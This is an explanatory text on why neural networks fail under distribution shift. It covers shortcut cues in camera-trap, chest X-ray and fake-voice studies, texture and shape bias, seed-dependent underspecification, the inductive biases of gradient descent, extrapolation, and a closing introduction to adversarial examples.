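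Camera traps are cameras fixed in the wild that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. The background hardly changes between pictures from the same camera, and each location has its own mix of species, so recognising the place helps in guessing the animal. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations and tested it on other pictures from those ten and on pictures from nine new ones. It got 19.1% of the animals wrong at familiar locations and 41.0% wrong at new ones, although the region was the same and the overall mix of species was similar.

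The researchers then cropped every picture to a box around the animal. The error rates fell to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones, so a new location still more than doubled the errors. The remaining gap suggests that scenery was not the whole explanation. Each box still contains a little background, but the locations also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier depended on the place, but not how much of this was due to the background. Beery and colleagues also give the cow example that later writers repeat. A commercial labelling service found the cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but its top labels for a cow on a beach were terms such as "water" and "seashore". This example uses only a handful of photographs, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the camera-trap pictures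 with photographs from the Serengeti to test recognition across continents.

The hospital where an X-ray was taken can also predict the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH. (Mount Sinai's labels included reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, which probably explains part of the difference.) Across these two collections, more than nine in ten X-rays labeled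 "pneumonia" came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the others came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, where identifying the hospital doesn't help. Networks trained at one hospital did about as well there (0.802 and 0.750), so much of the 0.931 must have come from telling the hospitals apart. In Indiana the combined network scored 0.815, which is well below 0.931 but in line with what it could do within a single hospital, and neither of the one-hospital networks did better there. Here the shortcut seems mainly to have inflated the score on the combined X-rays.

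A controlled version of the experiment suggests that relying on the hospital as a cue can also do harm. Zech and colleagues took 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH, kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the network had an AUC of 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The rise at the familiar hospitals is far too large to be chance. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana collection has only 39 cases of pneumonia.

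A separate network, trained only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Painting over the token would have done little to hide the hospital. On average, 36 of the 49 regions into which the network divided an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, perhaps because scanner settings and image compression leave traces everywhere.

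Training and using a system at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. A network could distinguish images taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two areas used scanners from different manufacturers, and the software stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

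Detectors of fake voices can rely on the silence around the speech. Researchers train and compare these detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a collection of genuine and computer-generated recordings. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that the genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end, since speech synthesisers usually produce none. A small network given only the length of the opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. This means that, with its threshold set to make the two error rates equal, it wrongly rejected 15.1% of genuine recordings and wrongly accepted 15.1% of fakes.

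Full detectors, which receive the whole recording, appear to have used the same cue. One detector's equal error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when the researchers trimmed the silences from the test recordings. Trimming only the test recordings is itself a distribution shift, which might account for some of that rise. But when they trimmed the training recordings as well, the equal error rates of three different designs still rose from 5.9–8.3% to 26.3–27.3%. The detectors had learned something about fake voices, but much less than their scores suggested, and a forger could presumably have fooled them more often by adding some silence. Müller and colleagues point out that a real pause contains faint noise from the room and the microphone, which a synthesiser may imitate badly, so a detector may reasonably use that noise. But the length of the pause reflects how people built the collection.

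The training transcripts can also contain things the designers don't want. In the 2022 paper that introduced Whisper, OpenAI's researchers reported that early versions tended to write down speakers' names, which were almost always wrong. Many of the training transcripts named the person speaking, although the 30 seconds of sound that Whisper receives at a time rarely reveal a name. A plausible guess lowered the loss, so the network learned to guess. A test set with the same kind of transcripts would not have penalized this habit, and might have rewarded an occasional correct guess. The researchers removed the habit with a short extra round of training on transcripts without names.

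### Stripes, skin and outlines

A network can also rely too heavily on one feature of the object itself. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, from slow changes in brightness across the whole image to fine stripes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, trained networks on ten ImageNet categories and looked for the frequencies the networks used to recognize each one. They removed one frequency at a time from a category's pictures, recorded how much the loss rose, and then kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised it most.

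ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, still recognised 80% of the zebras with so little of the picture left. It also answered "zebra" for about 12% of the pictures from the other nine categories when they were filtered in the same way, compared with 0.2% before filtering. The 12% is the more telling result, because it means a few frequencies can produce the answer "zebra" when there is no zebra. Not every category had such a shortcut. For six of the ten, the network recognised fewer than 15% of the filtered pictures.

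Filtered pictures look like nothing in the training data, so they are an imperfect guide to how the network handles whole pictures. Wang and colleagues also showed the network a person in zebra-patterned clothes, and it classified the picture as "zebra" with high confidence. In another test, they gave the networks pictures of horses and counted "zebra" as the right answer because the two animals have similar shapes. They took the very low scores as a sign of dependence on stripes, which is harder to accept because a person might well refuse to call a horse a zebra too.

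Removing one frequency shortcut sometimes produced another. When Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures with altered textures, the zebra shortcut disappeared. But the network now recognized Siamese cats by frequencies that Wang's team describes as carrying shape. From those frequencies, it labeled 98% of the Siamese cats and 55% of the other images "Siamese cat". The larger ResNet-50 relied less than ResNet-18 on a few frequencies to recognize zebras, but more to recognize airliners.

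Researchers have argued for years about whether networks recognise objects mainly by texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another, they made 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and ResNet-50, one of the four networks, chose it 22.1% of the time. These percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither.

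Texture is a useful cue on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an outline, still had the right category among its top five predictions for 70% of the test pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Trained and tested on these pictures, the patch network scored only 10%. When shape and texture indicated different categories, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time, up from 22% for the same design trained on the original pictures. The reliance on texture therefore depended heavily on the training data.

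Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They argue that the elephant skin also contained colour and fragments of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the cat, so the texture filled more of the image. The human participants had also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

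Their own test weakened one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as the parts of an animal. Twenty people and a dozen networks classified the altered pictures. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

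| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The 28% for ResNet-50 is good evidence that it does not rely on texture alone, although shuffling also adds artificial edges that may cause errors. The 80% is weaker evidence than it looks because, by the researchers' own measure, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, whereas the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape.

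A network can also be fairly accurate without the cue that decides its answer when cues conflict. In the cow-and-camel example, the background decides the answer whenever it conflicts with the outline. But with the background blanked out (b = 0), the same weights still get 80% right using the outline, which is 84% of the original accuracy. A conflict test measures which cue prevails when both are present, while a suppression test measures how much accuracy drops when one is missing. The same network can therefore classify by texture in most conflicts and still do fairly well without it.

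The two teams agree more about training. With a modern training recipe, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy after the finer shuffle, and CLIP came close to human performance on all four changes, though EfficientNet shows that newer networks don't always do better. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images, it depended more on texture for aerial and satellite images and more on colour for medical images. A wheat field seen from above is mostly texture, so texture would not count as a shortcut there.

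### Is "shortcut" only a name for disappointment?

A critic may say that calling a cue a "shortcut" only expresses the designer's disappointment, since the same cue can be a shortcut in one task and the right thing to use in another. Grass does predict cows, and in the worked example the background rule was the best one available. The network found a rule that works on the data it had, but the designer had hoped for a different one.

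In their essay on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". People also use context and recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but their recognition suffers much less than a network's when the context is missing.

The critic is right that the learner is not to blame. The training examples alone do not settle which rule the designers intended. Shape, size and position fit the pictures of stars and moons equally well, so somebody has to specify that position doesn't matter. Designers can do this before they see any failure by listing the distributions on which the system has to work, including those from other hospitals or with other backgrounds. A rule f is then a shortcut if err_P(f) is low, err_Q(f) is high for some distribution Q on the list, and another rule that the network could have learned does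 well on every distribution on the list. Without the last condition, a rule could count as a shortcut merely because the task is impossible. Whether a rule meets these conditions is a question of fact, even though the list reflects somebody's purposes. If a classifier will only sort pictures from the farms that supplied its training data, the list contains only P, and there is no reason to object to the background rule, which is 15 points better than the outline rule on P.

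The critic also has a point about using the word to explain a failure afterwards, when it is easy to find some cue to blame. The explanation is stronger when researchers change the suspected cue and accuracy changes with it, as happened when Zech and colleagues redistributed the pneumonia cases between the hospitals.

Even a long list of distributions can leave out an important case. Zech and colleagues mention X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that detects the tube might do well at one hospital after another, but it would be of little use in an emergency department, where the patients who need the diagnosis don't have a tube yet. Testing at more hospitals would not expose the network's reliance on the tube unless someone had specified that the system must find untreated patients.

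## Of the many rules that fit the training data, which does training choose?

Shape, size and position all fitted the pictures of stars and moons, so something other than the data led the network to use position. Researchers can test how far the data determine the rule a network learns by training the same network many times and changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the data alone determined the rule, all the copies would behave alike even on unfamiliar inputs.

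### The same training with a different seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet in this way. They also used a much larger network, Big Transfer (BiT), already trained on a separate collection of 300 million images. They repeated its final round of training, on ImageNet, 30 times, varying the seed and how they drew the starting values. They tested every copy on ObjectNet, the photographs of household objects in unusual positions, and on ImageNet-C at its strongest level of corruption. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

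| Test | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, spread | BiT, average | BiT, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.11 | 86.2 | 0.09 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures had almost no correlation with its accuracy on corrupted ones, so it didn't help identify the copies that handled corruption well. On ObjectNet, accuracy varied only slightly more than on ordinary pictures, but two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 51% of the photographs, compared with 25% for ImageNet pictures of the same categories. Some of that disagreement reflects low accuracy,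 because two networks that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different mappings that score about equally well on familiar data. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a rate of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. The early counts look the same in both cases, but in the standard model about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

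In the earlier example, the outline was 80% reliable and the background 95%, so the training data favoured the background and every copy would have learned to rely on it. Underspecification, by contrast, arises when a better rule fits the familiar data just as well but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

However, the differences between copies are small compared with the accuracy they all lose. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 points, so even a good seed recovers only a few points. Changing the seed is a limited way to explore the rules that fit, as D'Amour and colleagues point out. But the shared loss suggests that training tends to arrive at similar rules whatever the seed, and that most of these rules work badly on pixelated pictures.

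In speech, van den Berg, Ramabhadran and Picheny (2016), in *Training variance and performance evaluation of neural networks in speech*, had already reported substantial differences between training runs of the same recogniser. The closest counterpart to the image experiment is in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026), which used Granite-Speech, a recogniser built on a language model. Parts of the model were trained further on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, six times, each with a different random seed. On new audiobook recordings of the same kind, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the audiobooks did worst.

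As a share of the average error rate, the standard deviation was 1.1% on clean audiobooks, 4.7% on harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. So the low error rates on clean audiobooks, which leave little room for variation, don't fully explain the contrast.

All six runs began with identical weights, so the seed could affect training only through the order of the recordings and through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. When Ginjala and colleagues turned dropout off, most of the variation in how well the system served different groups of speakers remained, which suggests that it came from the order of the recordings. For Black speakers in another collection, changing the seed moved the error rate by up to 4.7 points. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed had less effect on most of these differences between groups, but not all. The study covers one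 family of recognisers and only the last stage of training, so a recogniser trained from scratch might vary more.

### What gradient descent does with two perfect cues

Models trained from different random seeds learn some of the same rules because they share an inductive bias. Even the simplest classifier has one, and a small example shows where it comes from.

Suppose we describe each picture of a cow or a camel with two numbers, x₁ for the outline and x₂ for the background. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. In every training picture, both numbers have the same sign as the label, but the background cue is three times as strong, so the input is (1, 3) for a cow and (−1, −3) for a camel. The classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and labels the picture a cow if the score is positive.

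With the usual loss for two categories, ln(1 + exp(−y·score)), a gradient descent step on one example is

w ← w + η · g · y · x, where g = 1 / (1 + exp(y · score))

The factor g is always positive, and it shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident of the right answer. The product y · x is (1, 3) for a cow and also for a camel, where it is (−1) · (−1, −3). Every step therefore pushes the weights in the same direction, and if they start at zero, they always have the form a · (1, 3) for some positive a. More training or more examples only increase a.

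Now put a cow on sand, so that the input is (1, −3). The score is

a · (1 · 1 + 3 · (−3)) = a · (1 − 9) = −8a

and the classifier answers "camel". The outline alone would have been enough, since the weights (1, 0) classify every training picture correctly and this one too. In fact any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ > 0 fit the training data perfectly. Those that also survive the switch of background satisfy w₁ > 3|w₂|, and they make up about a fifth of the possible directions. Gradient descent goes to the exact middle of the range that fits, which is the rule that separates the two categories by the widest margin, and the middle lies well outside that fifth.

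If the background had strength k instead of 3, the score would be a · (1 − k²). The classifier would fail for any k above 1 and succeed for any k below 1, although the background predicts the label perfectly in both cases. The result depends on how large the cue is in the classifier's input. Dividing the second number by six before training would reduce k to 0.5, and the classifier would get the cow on sand right. The same arithmetic applies to a detector of fake voices if the first number represents the sound of the voice and the second represents the length of the opening silence.

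The example also shows how the random seed can affect which rule training chooses. If the weights start at random values instead of zero, they have the form a · (1, 3) + b · (3, −1). The second part contributes nothing to any training score, because 3 · 1 − 1 · 3 = 0, so training never changes b. Suppose two copies of the model both have a = 0.5, but one has b = 0 and the other has b = 1. Both give every training cow a score of 5, but for the cow on sand, the first gives −4 and the second gives +2. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would gradually shrink b to zero, and both copies would then get the cow on sand wrong.

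### A preference for the simplest cue

In that example, outline and background were equally simple, since a single threshold on either number was enough to predict the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied what happens when one cue is simpler than the other. They built inputs from separate numbers and measured how simple each number was by how many straight-line pieces a rule needs to read the label from it. A simple cue is positive for one category and negative for the other. For a complex cue, the two categories alternate in five or seven bands along the number line, so a rule has to switch its answer several times.

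The networks used only the simple cue. Shah and colleagues tested this by shuffling cues among the test inputs, so that a shuffled cue no longer carried any information about the label. When they shuffled the simple cue, the networks did no better than guessing. Shuffling all the complex cues together had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and each was enough to get every answer right. The networks were able to learn the complex cues too, and did so when the researchers removed the simple one.

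The networks preferred the simple cue even when it was less reliable. In one test, a network using only the simple cue could reach at most 95% accuracy, while each complex cue allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple cue alone and got about 95% of new inputs right. The bias therefore lowered even the ordinary test score, whereas the 95% background in the earlier example had raised it.

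The researchers also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. It holds even if the simple cue separates the categories by a much smaller margin than the complex one, so simplicity can matter more than the cue strength that decided the (1, 3) example.

All this evidence comes from artificial data. The most realistic test used images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy from the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when the digit was uninformative. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that networks rely on accompanying cues in real photographs because those cues are simple. Testing this would require comparing the complexity of a cow's outline with that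 of a patch of grass, and their measure does not extend to real photographs in any obvious way. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note the same difficulty and define simplicity bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

### Why a few counterexamples may not be enough

Real collections usually contain some cows on sand. In the (1, 3) example, even one such picture would in principle change the widest-margin rule to (1, 0), which ignores the background. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study tasks in which the core cue is always correct and a straight-line rule can use it, while the accompanying cue is sometimes wrong. The accompanying cue is neither more reliable nor simpler to use than the core cue, yet classifiers still rely on it, and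 Nagarajan and colleagues found two separate reasons.

One reason a classifier may rely on the background is called a geometric skew. A real outline takes many numbers to describe, and some outlines are harder to classify than others. The more pictures a classifier must get right by a fixed margin, the larger the weights it needs, presumably because a larger collection contains more odd cases. Gradient descent on a linear classifier tends towards the smallest weights that achieve the margin. It can therefore keep the weights smaller by using the background for the many ordinary pictures and the outline only for the few exceptions.

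Let r be the size of the outline weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. If the background takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w_b in the widest-margin rule satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_b ≤ 1/r − 1

If exceptions are rare enough that r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Switching the background then lowers the score by at least 1.2, so a picture that was classified correctly by a margin of 1 becomes an error. As exceptions become more common, r approaches 1 and the weight must approach zero.

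The other reason is a statistical skew, whose effect fades slowly during training. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first step follows the average picture. If the background has strength 3 and agrees with the label in 95% of the pictures, the average is 1 for the outline and 3 · (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7 for the background, so the first step is in almost the same direction as before. The exceptions pull the weights back later, but by then most losses are small, and so are the steps. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, the influence of the background relative to the outline falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million.

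Their experiment on the statistical skew changed only how often each image appeared. They made two copies of each image in a set, one with an added cue that agreed with the label and one with the cue reversed. They then created a second set by duplicating the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Both sets contained the same distinct images, so the widest-margin rule was the same for both. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the added cue, for both handwritten digits and small photographs.

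These experiments used ordinary networks and real images, but the researchers added the cues themselves. When they drew a line on each CIFAR-10 picture in a colour that usually matched the category, a ResNet lost at least 10 points of accuracy once the colour no longer predicted the category. The theorems cover only linear classifiers. Applying them to deep networks relies on the observation that deep networks fail in the same circumstances.

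In one experiment that doesn't fit the usual account of shortcuts, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most training pictures of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. When all the test pictures were green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points, even though the tint gave no information about the label. They traced the failure to a hidden correlation between the label and a particular difference between the colour channels.

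### Cues that predict nothing

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) go further in *Feature Contamination*, arguing that networks learn background features even when these have no correlation with the label. The mechanism depends on ReLU, the step in which each unit replaces negative values with zero.

Suppose each picture has an outline feature, which is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and a brightness feature, which averages 0.5 for both. In a linear classifier, cow pictures raise the weight on brightness by 0.5 on average and camel pictures lower it by 0.5, so the two effects cancel. In a network of ReLU units, however, units tend to specialise during training, and one may come to respond to cows and output zero for camels. An example doesn't change a unit's weights when the unit outputs zero, so only cow pictures now affect this unit's weight on brightness, and it keeps growing.

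Small weights on background features do no harm while the background stays the same. Suppose the outline adds 1 to the unit's total, and twenty background features, each with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 0.5, together add another 1. If a new setting changes all twenty values to −0.5, the background subtracts 1 instead. The total falls from 2 to 0 and the unit switches off, even though the outline is as clear as before.

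Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units but not in linear networks. In their setting, the core features predict the label perfectly and have nothing in common with the background features, which rules out most other explanations. However, they assume a severe shift in which every background feature changes sign. The theorem also does not directly give an error rate, because it concerns the loss on shifted inputs, which can be high even when the scores only shrink towards zero.

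Their evidence from real photographs is an experiment with CLIP. They trained a second network with the same design but random starting weights to reproduce the list of numbers that CLIP computes for each training picture. They fitted a simple linear classifier to the numbers from each network and tested both on eight collections of shifted pictures. The copy did about as well as CLIP on familiar pictures, but on the ImageNet-based tests it closed only about half the gap in effective robustness between CLIP and ordinary networks. It also did worse on camera-trap pictures and on pictures in other styles.

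Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts cannot explain this, because the copy should have inherited any shortcuts CLIP had. That seems right, but feature contamination is not the only other possible explanation. A network can match CLIP on the training pictures and still differ from it on others, so we would also expect a gap from underspecification alone. They also found that units in the copied networks specialise by category, as the theory requires, and become less selective on shifted pictures. These findings make the mechanism plausible in deep networks, but they don't show how much of the lost accuracy it causes.

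### Where there are no examples at all

A network gives an answer for every input, and its design largely determines the answer for inputs unlike its training data. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each unit switches on or off at most once as the input moves away from the data in a fixed direction. A unit adds a straight line to the output when it is on and nothing when it is off. After the last switch, the output is a sum of straight lines, which is itself a straight line.

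This much follows from the definition of ReLU, and the last switch could in principle lie very far away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that in practice the line begins almost as soon as the training data end. They trained networks of various depths and widths on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs just outside the training range. The fit was nearly perfect, with R² above 0.99. Suppose such a network learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1 and then continues with the slope it had at the edge, which is 2. At x = 3 it outputs 5 instead of 9. (In a classifier, scores that keep growing along a line also produce high confidence far from the data.)

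The proof covers two-layer networks that are infinitely wide and train in infinitesimally small steps. Networks with other nonlinear functions extrapolate differently. A two-layer network whose units square their input extrapolated x² well, but a four-layer version did not. All these networks can fit the examples between −1 and 1, so their design determines what they predict at x = 3.

Photographs cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data in this way, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. A related result is more relevant to photographs. Xu and colleagues showed that a ReLU network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if its training data extend in every direction from the origin, and that it may fail if some directions are missing. The inputs in the (1, 3) example lie on a single line, and the cow on sand lies off that line. Xu and colleagues make the same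 connection, noting that if camels appear only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing from the training data, and the network's inductive bias determines how it handles them.

Theory doesn't rule out good behaviour beyond the training data. *Into the danger zone*, a mathematical paper of 2026, shows that stable extrapolation is possible even with very many input variables, if the function is smooth and the influence of the variables decreases in a known way. In one dimension, stability replaces a very fast decline in error with a much slower one. The loss is smaller in infinitely many dimensions, where the error declines slowly anyway. The function from an image's pixels to "is this a cow?" may not meet these conditions, and nobody can specify in advance how much each pixel counts.

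### Is it interpolation or extrapolation?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues against the common description of neural networks as good at interpolating and bad at extrapolating. It uses a standard definition, in which a new input counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, meaning that it is a weighted average of training inputs. In one dimension, the hull is the range between the smallest and largest examples. A photograph falls outside the hull if even one of its pixels is brighter than the same pixel in every training picture, and there are many other ways to fall outside.

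For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, it takes roughly 2^(d/2) / d examples for new points to fall inside the convex hull of the examples. With d = 100, that is about 11 trillion, and an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues also tested whether interpolation happens in the numbers that a trained ResNet-18 computes from each picture. When they picked 30 of its 512 numbers at random, only 1% of ImageNet test pictures lay inside the hull. They conclude that successful networks extrapolate all the time.

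Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that earlier work looked in the wrong space. If two training points lie at the ends of an arc, a new point halfway along the arc is between them in an obvious sense, but it is not on the straight line joining them, so their convex hull excludes it. To straighten such arcs, he compressed the 128 numbers in the last layer of small networks to between four and eight, which were enough to preserve accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In that compressed space, most test pictures lay inside the convex hull of the training data.

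This reply is weaker than it looks, because in a few dimensions almost everything lies inside the hull. When Balestriero and colleagues described each picture by ten numbers from an untrained network, about 90% of test pictures fell inside, even though the network had learned nothing. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that whether a picture lies inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network gets it right, and that its distance to the nearest training examples, measured in the network's own space, is a better one. Balestriero and colleagues agree that the hull doesn't predict performance.

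The hull-based definition does little to explain brittleness. Ordinary ImageNet test pictures fall outside the hull of the training pictures, and ObjectNet photographs almost certainly do too, yet classifiers do well on the ImageNet pictures and badly on ObjectNet. Bonnasse-Gahot's measure of distance is more promising, but it depends on what the network has learned. If a network ignores outlines, a picture of a cow on sand may lie very close to the training pictures of camels.

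### Why a network needs some preference

A network needs an inductive bias to generalise beyond its training data. Suppose each input consists of ten yes-or-no cues, giving 1,024 possible inputs, and a training set gives the right answers for 500 of them. Each of the other 524 answers could be yes or no, so 2^524 rules fit the data perfectly. For any input outside the training set, exactly half of those rules answer yes and half answer no. A learner with no preference among the rules could only guess on such an input, however many of the other answers it had memorised.

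Large networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels. In principle they could also fit real labels with rules that fail on every new picture, but in practice they rarely do. *Spectral Methods* (2026) gives the common explanation that training finds simple models even though much more complex ones would also fit. Some of this preference exists before training starts. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes earlier work which found that the mapping from weights to functions is biased towards simple functions, so random weights tend to produce one. In other experiments it describes, strengthening the preference for simplicity improved performance on image tasks.

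How much simplicity helps seems to depend on the task. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites an argument that the preference built into ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for tables of data, where the right rule may change abruptly from one value to the next. Classical learning theory proves that a learner restricted to a whole class of rules that is simple will do about as well on new data as on its training data. The newer accounts rely instead on the simplicity of the single rule that training finds, and the paper points out that no comparable proof exists for that.

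## Why can a change too small to notice alter the answer?

The unfamiliar inputs discussed so far, such as a child's voice or a cow on a beach, differ from the training data in ways that people can hear or see. But a network can also fail on a picture that looks just like one it gets right. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, December 2013) reported this for deep networks. The researchers had a program search for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. AlexNet labelled various ordinary photographs "ostrich" after changes that were typically smaller than two of the 255 steps between the darkest and the brightest value. The researchers called the altered pictures adversarial examples, meaning inputs that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a network gets them wrong. They found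 one for every picture they tried, in every network they studied.

Random changes do far less harm than deliberate ones. In a test on handwritten digits, random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits still left 51% of them correctly classified. Deliberate changes about one sixteenth as large left none correctly classified. The deliberately altered digits also fooled networks they were not made for, though much less often. Digits altered to fool one small network raised a larger network's error rate from 0% to 6.6%, and those made for the larger network raised the smaller one's error rate from 0% to 20.3%. Random noise stronger than these changes caused no errors in either network.

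### Many small pushes in the same direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they are too simple. Many networks behave roughly like a weighted sum of their inputs, and a sum over many inputs can change a lot when each input changes a little. A year earlier, Szegedy's team had suspected almost the opposite, that adversarial examples lay in small, isolated pockets created by the network's complicated shape.

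Take a classifier that computes the log-odds that a picture shows a cow as a plain weighted sum of its values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and change every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. If every change pushes the sum the same way, the log-odds move by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

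A confidence of 95% corresponds to log-odds of about 2.9. Subtracting 5.9 gives −3.0, which is a confidence of 5%.

Now make changes of the same size but choose each sign by tossing a coin. Most of the pushes cancel, and the typical movement is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

which shifts the confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For random changes to typically move the log-odds by 5.9, they would have to be 388 times as large, or about one and a half times the whole range from black to white. With n values, the aligned effect grows in proportion to n and the random effect only to √n. A classifier can therefore be almost immune to random noise and still give way to a deliberate change of the same size.

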